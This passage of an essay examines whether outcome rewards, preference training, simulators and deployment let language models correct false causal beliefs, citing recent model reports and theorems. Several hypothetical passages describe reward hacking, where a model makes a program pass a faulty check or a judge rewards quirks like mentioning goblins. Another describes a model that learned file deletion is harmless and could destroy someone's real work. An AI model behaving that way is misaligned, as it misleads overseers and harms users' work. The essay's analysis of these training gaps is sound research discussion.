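| Simulated environments | The model | Whatever the designers randomise | The simulator's rules | During the rollout, if the simulator is accurate |
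| Deployment | The model and its users | Users, requests and real conditions | The way the product works | After seconds or years, or never |

*A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (Kori and Russo, 2026) states when a record of actions and results shows what the actions cause. Either the actions must be chosen at random, or the record must include everything that influenced both the choice and the result. Every action must also have some chance of occurring in each situation. Text often omits some of the influences on both choice and result because people leave out their reasons for acting.

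The second condition should be easier to meet when a model chooses its own actions. Its choices depend only on its input and on random sampling, so nothing missing from the input can influence both the choice and the result. This is an inference from how language models work. The requirement that every action has some chance of occurring can still fail, as it did once the maze agent had settled on its routes.

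In preference training, the model acts by writing answers, and a judge chooses between them. This tests the model's beliefs about what the judge likes. A model that recommends a useless medicine learns whether the judge approved, but not whether the medicine works, because no patient takes it. ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins came from this kind of test, because using the word did tend to raise the score.

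*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a paper on a Chinese language model, describes a further step called on-policy distillation. The model writes its own answers, and the developers measure how likely a teacher model would have been to continue in the same way. Like the expert labels in DAgger, this corrects the learner in situations it has created. But it checks the learner's beliefs only against the teacher's, so any false belief they share would survive.

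Outcome rewards supply far more direct tests. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes training on more than 100,000 programming tasks, 150,000 search tasks and 50,000 tasks for general agents. Some tasks include a file for building the software environment and a set of test cases, so the model can run commands and have the results checked. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on reinforcement learning environments over the following year.

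If a model attempted each of the 300,000 tasks 16 times and took 50 actions per attempt, it would take 240 million actions. The 16 and the 50 are invented, but even much smaller numbers would give millions of actions, far more than the 10 experiments that 1,000 variables require. But unlike a scientist, who chooses which variables to randomise, a model can change only what its tools reach, and it tends to change what it expects to help.

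Developers also select the tasks. The pipeline for *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* removes duplicates and adjusts the difficulty. As Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues explain, a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all succeed, so developers have a reason to discard tasks that are too easy for it. Discarding these tasks saves computing time but doesn't remove shortcuts. If a shortcut always solves a task, training on that task won't discourage the shortcut, and neither will discarding the task.

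Simulated environments let designers vary more, including things too dangerous or expensive to vary in reality. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes agent tasks that a language model wrote, some of them difficult even for leading models from other companies. If a model that writes a task has a false belief about causes, it may build that belief into the task, and an agent that acts on the same belief would then be rewarded.

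*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) includes a theorem about systems that choose between options by predicting what would happen if somebody tried them. However long such a system runs its predictions, it can't choose better than the best decision its original information supports. The theorem isn't about training in simulators, but the same reasoning seems to apply. Suppose a simulator has learned about weather only from ordinary barometer records, which include no days when somebody pushed the dial. An agent can push the simulated dial a million times, but the result will reflect whatever assumptions the simulator happens to contain.

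Deployment exposes the model to real conditions. Robot developers already train on the robot's own attempts and on people's corrections, as Torne and colleagues do. A chatbot that recommends a repair may never receive feedback on whether the machine worked afterwards, and the users who report back may differ from those who don't. Even when users complain, finding the cause can take months, as it did with the goblins.

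### Beliefs that training tests often, and seldom

Training with outcome rewards should be very good at correcting beliefs about the immediate effects of a model's actions on software. A model can check whether a command creates a file by running it and looking. It will try similar commands in thousands of different projects, and an accidental correlation is unlikely to hold in all of them. Error messages often arrive within seconds, and a wrong belief usually loses the model the reward.

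Rare events are harder to learn to handle. Suppose a fault appears in one task in 100,000, and training includes 625,000 groups of 16 attempts. About six groups will meet the fault, and if each attempt has a 1% chance of handling it correctly, only about one group will contain a success. The locked-chest game required about 35 such groups for an even chance of learning. Designers who know about the fault can put it in one task in 100, but that doesn't help with faults nobody has thought of.

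Slow effects go uncorrected when the rollout ends before they appear. A program may pass all its tests but leak a little memory every hour, so that the server crashes three weeks later. If the rollout lasts an hour, the leaking program gets the same reward as a sound one. A simulator can run slow processes faster than real time, provided that its designers know which ones to include.

GRPO needs several attempts at the same problem, but some events happen only once. Nobody can run a company merger 16 times from the same starting point. A model can learn from records of other mergers, but the companies had reasons for merging, and those reasons may also have affected the results.

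Developers seldom let a model test dangerous actions, and with good reason. A model may wrongly believe that cutting power to one part of a grid is safe, or that it is disastrous, but nobody should let it experiment on a real grid to find out. A simulated grid is much better than nothing, but the model then learns how the simulated grid fails, which may differ from how a real one does.

The errors that are hardest to correct may concern features that every training environment shares, because more tasks of the same kind can't expose them. Suppose all 300,000 tasks run in temporary copies of a computer system that disappear after each attempt. Deleting an unfamiliar file is harmless there unless the task needs it. A model might learn that deleting such files is harmless in general, or only in temporary copies. Both beliefs lead to the same actions in every task, and so to the same rewards,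 but a model with the first belief could destroy somebody's work in a real office.

Training tasks also share automatic checking. "Make the program work" and "make the program pass the check" lead to the same actions wherever the check is accurate. A few tasks with a faulty check could separate the two, but only if something other than that check decides the reward. Otherwise, they would reward passing the check even when the program doesn't work. Every training task also takes place during training, so training alone can't show a model what changes when it ends.

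These arguments concern what training could reveal, and their examples are hypothetical, so they don't show that current models hold any of these false beliefs. A model may have learned the truth from text, or may generalise correctly even though its rewards never required it to.

### The case that broad training is enough

One reason for optimism is that developers want agents that can do many things in many settings. If they succeed, the theorems imply that the agents will have learned a good deal about causes. Richens and colleagues also note that, in their proof, success at a small set of simple goals is enough to determine the world model. An agent could in principle use that model to pursue goals it has never encountered.

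They tested the method on agents in a random world with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions. Even so, the recovered world models became more accurate, on average, as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This is a measurement, but it comes from a very small world that the agents had explored by acting at random, which is much closer to a scientist's coin toss than to a trained model's behaviour.

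Reports on large models show that broad training also transfers. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* found that reinforcement learning on programming tasks improved results on other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning. In *DeepSeek-V3.2*, training only on invented agent tasks improved results on three outside tests of tool use. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports little change in training methods and attributes essentially all of the model's gains to larger, more varied and more easily checked tasks and environments.

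A model that has learned how to test beliefs also doesn't need to have tested every belief during training. In the locked-chest and blicket experiments, the habit of testing carried over to new problems. An agent with this habit could discover on its first day in an office that the files there belong to somebody.

### The case that it is not enough

Sceptics accept these results but question whether a model that does well on many tasks can also cope with shifts in every variable that matters. Richens and Everitt's theorem requires the ability to cope with such shifts, but the reports on large models measure performance across tasks. The thousand climates would count as very diverse by most measures, yet they did not correct the false belief.

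The transfer results have a similar gap. Mathematics, programming and tool use differ, but the tests of all three give quick results and usually start afresh for each problem. Improvement on all three shows that a model's skills carry over between such tasks, but not that it understands slow or irreversible effects or would behave differently where its actions have lasting consequences. This gap is an inference from the kinds of test used, and a model might also do well where effects are slow or lasting.

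A habit of testing helps only when the agent has a reason to doubt its belief and can test it safely. The agent in the office may see no reason to check who owns a file if deleting files has never caused trouble. If the belief concerns a power grid, a careful agent will rightly refuse to experiment. It might consult a person or a manual instead, but then the quality of its belief depends on what other people have found out.

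Both arguments look right, but about different beliefs. Models test quick, repeatable effects with their own tools so often and in such varied ways that lasting causal confusion about them is unlikely, although nobody has measured how often it remains. For effects that training never separates from their correlates, the formal results give no reason to expect more training of the same kind to correct the confusion. The remaining dispute is over what a model does with those uncorrected beliefs when it has also read widely and learned to investigate, and success rates on familiar kinds of task can't settle it.

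Designers can move a belief from the second group to the first by changing the environment, as researchers did by moving the coin in CoinRun. Developers could let some files in the training environments belong to simulated colleagues who need them a week later. This particular change would be easy to make, but someone has to suspect the false belief before they can design a task where it fails.
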